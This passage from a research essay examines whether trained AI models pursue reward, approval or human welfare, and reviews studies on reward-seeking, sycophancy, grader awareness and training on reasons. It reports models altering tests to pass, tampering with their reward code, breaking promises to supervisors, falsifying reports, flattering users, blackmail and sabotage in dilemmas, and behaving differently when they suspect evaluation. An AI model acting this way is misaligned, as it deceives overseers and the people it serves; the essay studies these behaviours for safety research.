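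On this view, the flattering assistant might be like a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. The alarm's function is still to detect fires, and the assistant's function would still be to benefit patients, even though it often fails to.

One difficulty is that designers can have several intentions. A company may want its assistant both to help patients and to keep them subscribing, while the engineer who writes the training code may just be trying to raise the ratings. Even if everyone involved wanted only to benefit patients, their intention would settle only what the assistant was supposed to do, which may differ from what it wants. Parents who send their daughter to medical school so that she will become rich don't thereby make wealth her goal.

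Designers' intentions may more naturally determine the function of the training than the content of the assistant's goal. Butlin notes that ways of learning have their own functions, which in artificial systems come from design. The training could therefore have the function of producing an assistant that cares about its patients. If the assistant cared about approval instead, the training would have malfunctioned, but the assistant's goal would still be approval.

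## What do trained models pursue when reward, approval and welfare diverge?

Pursuing reward, approval or welfare usually leads to the same behaviour. To find out which a model is pursuing, researchers have to make the three diverge, or make the model believe that they do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took the second approach. They trained two copies of the same model on documents that implied opposite things about what its grader rewards, then measured how differently the copies behaved.

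### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Suppose we train one copy of the medical assistant on memos and articles that describe its grader as rewarding short replies and its patients as preferring long ones, and a second copy on documents that describe the reverse. If the first copy then writes short replies and the second writes long ones, both are following the grader's preference. If the lengths are the other way around, both are following the patients' preference.

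Højmark and colleagues did this with programming style. Their models had to choose between equally good ways of writing code, such as single or double quotation marks around a piece of text. Let f be one option, G the grader and D an opposing party, such as the model's users or its developer. R is the rate at which a copy chooses f, given what it has learned about the two parties' preferences. The grader gap is then

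R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader against the other party.

The setup includes an opposing party because a model that learns one party's preference may assume that others share it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favoured a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Similarly, a model that learns that its grader likes single quotation marks might use them because it thinks its users want them, unless it also learns that its users don't.

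The researchers trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, half about one party and half about the other. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed an AI system complying with them, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often treated this as a possible test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked just like concern for users.

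### A gap that grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They used three style choices and four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law). The parties form six pairs, with two directions for each pair, so they trained 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 copies of each checkpoint.

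Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other three parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear on short programming problems, but smaller and less certain on some other tests. The researchers considered several other explanations, including that later checkpoints might absorb documents better or reason for longer, and found none that adequately accounted for the trend. However, the trend comes from a single training run.

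These averages are in log-odds, where a rate p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate close to 0 or 1 has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 and the second by 11.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

Using the wrong quotation marks does little harm, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a tool it had to promise a supervisor never to use.

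An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time in the same two conditions. The last two columns use these rates to show how often some simple motives would wrongly predict each checkpoint's choice, averaged over the two conditions.

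| Motive | If the grader rewards finishing | If the grader rewards honesty | Wrong for early checkpoint | Wrong for late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the grader rewards | Breaks promise | Keeps promise | 42% | 11% |
| Do what the leadership wants | Keeps promise | Breaks promise | 58% | 89% |
| Always finish the task | Breaks promise | Breaks promise | 68% | 52% |
| Always keep promises | Keeps promise | Keeps promise | 32% | 48% |

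Keeping promises fits the early checkpoint best, though not well. Doing what the grader rewards fits the late checkpoint far better than the others, so an interpreter could choose it from this list without considering eligibility.

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The documents may also have made honesty more salient in general, which the researchers suspect is why both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate. But that can't explain the gap between the late checkpoint's two copies, because both had read about honesty. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, in which the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators.

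### Testing the method on models with known aims

The gap is informative only if it reflects what a model is aiming at. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, every version favored the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 points against users.

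The user-pleasing version did less well elsewhere, slightly favouring the grader over users on three of the four tests. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the extra training moved it towards users, so the researchers attribute the result to this version of the model rather than to the measurement. That is plausible, but the method's clearest failure still came in the case closest to approval-seeking.

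The other check used models that Redwood Research had separately trained with rewards for code that passed automated tests. These models had learned to cheat by altering the tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weights model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of doing that wouldn't explain why these models also adopted the grader's preferred programming style.

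### Whose preferences, and why follow them?

These results don't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the two look the same while a grader is present. They should differ once graders can no longer affect anything else the model cares about, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep earning it. So the late o3 checkpoint might want reward, or it might want influence over its deployment, like some of Redwood's fitness-seekers.

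The experiment also has no condition that represents welfare. Every party in it has preferences, so a model that sided with users could be seeking their approval. To separate approval from welfare in the medical assistant, we could train one copy on documents in which drug A cures patients and drug B only pleases them, and another on documents in which the effects are swapped. If both copies always recommended the drug they believed would cure patients, even when patients would rate it badly, seeking approval would be a poor explanation of their behaviour.

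Interpreting the results also takes some of Lewis's charity. Training on documents changes a model's weights, and its later behaviour can't prove that this changed only its beliefs and not its desires. An interpreter could claim that one copy had come to love single quotation marks and the other double ones, and that neither cared about its grader. It is more reasonable to conclude that their beliefs changed, since reading that a grader likes something is a good reason to believe it does but a poor reason to start liking the thing oneself. But the researchers still have to assume that the training had no unintended effects that could produce the gap.

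They also assume that the model's concept of its grader matches the one in the documents, because they regard the grader, the user and the developer as natural abstractions that any capable model has reason to represent. If the two concepts don't match, a small gap might mean only that the model didn't connect the grader in the documents with whatever it had learned to satisfy.

### Signs of grader awareness in newer models

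Developers have reported related evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. As Højmark and colleagues recount, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early snapshots of the model that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. Anthropic also looked for grader awareness in the model's internal activity and found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

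The card for Claude Fable 5 has stronger evidence. The model represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When researchers steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was helping it score well. Digital Applied (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of such exploitation, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading and about 6% were actively exploitative. Awareness fell to about 3% in real deployment. It mainly affected how the model presented its work, for example through more hedging, rather than the code itself.

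*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the shorter account of the o3 study, points out that grader awareness is not a direct measure of reward-seeking. A doctor who knows that an inspector is in the room may treat patients as usual.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of whether the model's awareness of being tested made it behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge found that the model's internal activity connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

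peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such an effect in one environment where Claude models tend to cheat. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate hardly moved, going from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model that wanted the approval of whoever ran the benchmark would respond like Fable 5.2, but so would a model that took the sentence as a hint that shortcuts were against the rules.

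### When people prefer the worse advice

Most of these tests involve programming, where what a grader rewards conflicts with what somebody asked for. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter people or agree with them, comes closer to the conflict between approval and welfare. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers then had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one. People who had talked to the sycophantic model were surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

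If making peace would have been good for these people, they approved more strongly of the replies that served them worse. A model trained on such ratings could easily predict the raters' errors, since people like to hear that they are right. When errors are this predictable, approval matches feedback noticeably better than welfare does.

The study doesn't reveal whether the models were seeking approval or just agreeing out of habit, though.

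### From running right to rewriting the reward

In an older experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a video game earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right, and did so even when the coin was somewhere else. Its goal was therefore neither the coin, as the developers intended, nor reward, since an agent pursuing reward would have gone to the coin. Reward had matched the feedback in training as well as the coin and the right-hand end had, so matching the feedback isn't enough to make something an agent's goal. However, this agent probably had no concept of reward, whereas a language model may have one before it receives any reward.

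In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had never been trained to do so. A comparison model without the earlier training never altered its reward in 100,000 trials.

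This is close to the case in which the medical assistant can write to its ratings log. Training on flattery and minor cheating did make the model newly willing to tamper, but it tampered only about 1 time in 700. An agent that wanted only reward and understood its situation would have tampered nearly every time. Reward was therefore probably not the model's only goal, unless the model usually failed to notice the opportunity.

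*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. Telling the models during training that the shortcuts were acceptable made this wider misbehaviour much less common, even though they still took the shortcuts. The same rewarded actions can therefore lead to different dispositions, depending partly on how the model understands them.

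In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model took whatever actions it thought would earn a high reward in the current episode, including harmful and deceptive ones. But it appeared aligned when nothing suggested grading, or when an aligned model would have acted the same way as a reward-seeking one, and it showed no signs of the broader misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found. Reward describes this model's goal well in some situations, but in others its behaviour gives no reason to think it pursues reward rather than what its developers intended.

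### Training on reasons

If training mainly taught models what their graders reward, good behaviour should carry over poorly to situations unlike those in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that how well it carries over depends on what the training contains. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time.

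Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant explain its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and almost tripling the amount of this training lowered it to about 1%.

Another set of examples worked just as well with about 1/28 as much text. In these, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant only gave thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last preparation step, a model rewrote each reply to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

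The Claude Sonnet 4 model trained on giving advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model that had learned only which answers score well on a certain kind of dilemma would probably behave like Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4's results are harder to explain that way, because training on advising other people changed what it did when it could act for itself.

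A model can behave well in a fictional dilemma because it recognises a test. Sonnet 4 finished its initial training before Anthropic published these scenarios, so it couldn't have remembered them, but it might still have suspected a test. Most of the experiments also trained the model to imitate examples, so it had no reward to seek. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, provided the rewards matched what they wanted.

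They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with a different model and different documents. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after training on reasoning. On more realistic tests, scores were about the same whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. So developers can't count on such documents to give a model lasting values.

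Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied ties between goals more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave the models identical alignment training. The alignment examples fitted more than one value, and the earlier documents influenced which one a model adopted. For the medical assistant, this suggests that developers might make welfare a more likely goal before any patient has rated a reply, whichever of the candidates is the most natural property.

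Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about how far such training reaches. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that their most direct method had narrow effects. But Lindsey's update came seven months later, from a team that investigates misbehaviour in Anthropic's newest models, which suggests the better methods had not solved the problem.

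### Fit without eligibility

Paul Christiano makes a bolder claim in his lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues from recent evidence that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. The late o3 checkpoint and Anthropic's reward-hacking model fit that description well, at least on tasks that resemble their training, but the models that learned to give ethical advice fit it less well.

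All of this evidence concerns dispositions, so it can show which goal better fits a model's behaviour but not which property is more natural. For example, Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach models what a grader rewards. A model whose goal is a favourable verdict from its grader would respond to those documents in the same way as one whose goal is a high number in a log. Researchers could distinguish the two goals by teaching a model that verdicts and numbers sometimes differ, but that would still only test which goal fits the model's behaviour.

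The results also suggest that a model's motives may vary with the situation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain range of inputs, because a model might rely on a sense of what satisfies users when it is in ordinary conversation and reason about graders when it writes code. Suppose the medical assistant pursues high ratings whenever it notices a rating form and otherwise does what is best for its patients. It may always value both, in which case it should accept a lower rating when a patient's life is at stake, even if it has noticed the form. Lewis's theory can represent this with a single V that gives weight to both ratings and welfare.

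If the assistant instead ignored its patients' health completely whenever it saw a form, no fixed weighting would fit. An interpreter could say its goal is to get high ratings when there is a form and to help patients when there isn't. That goal fits perfectly, but it is disjunctive, which makes it less eligible on Lewis's theory. An interpreter could also treat the assistant as two agents, each with a simpler goal. If neither reading is clearly better, there may be no fact about which single thing the assistant's goal refers to, even though we could predict what it would do in every conversation.
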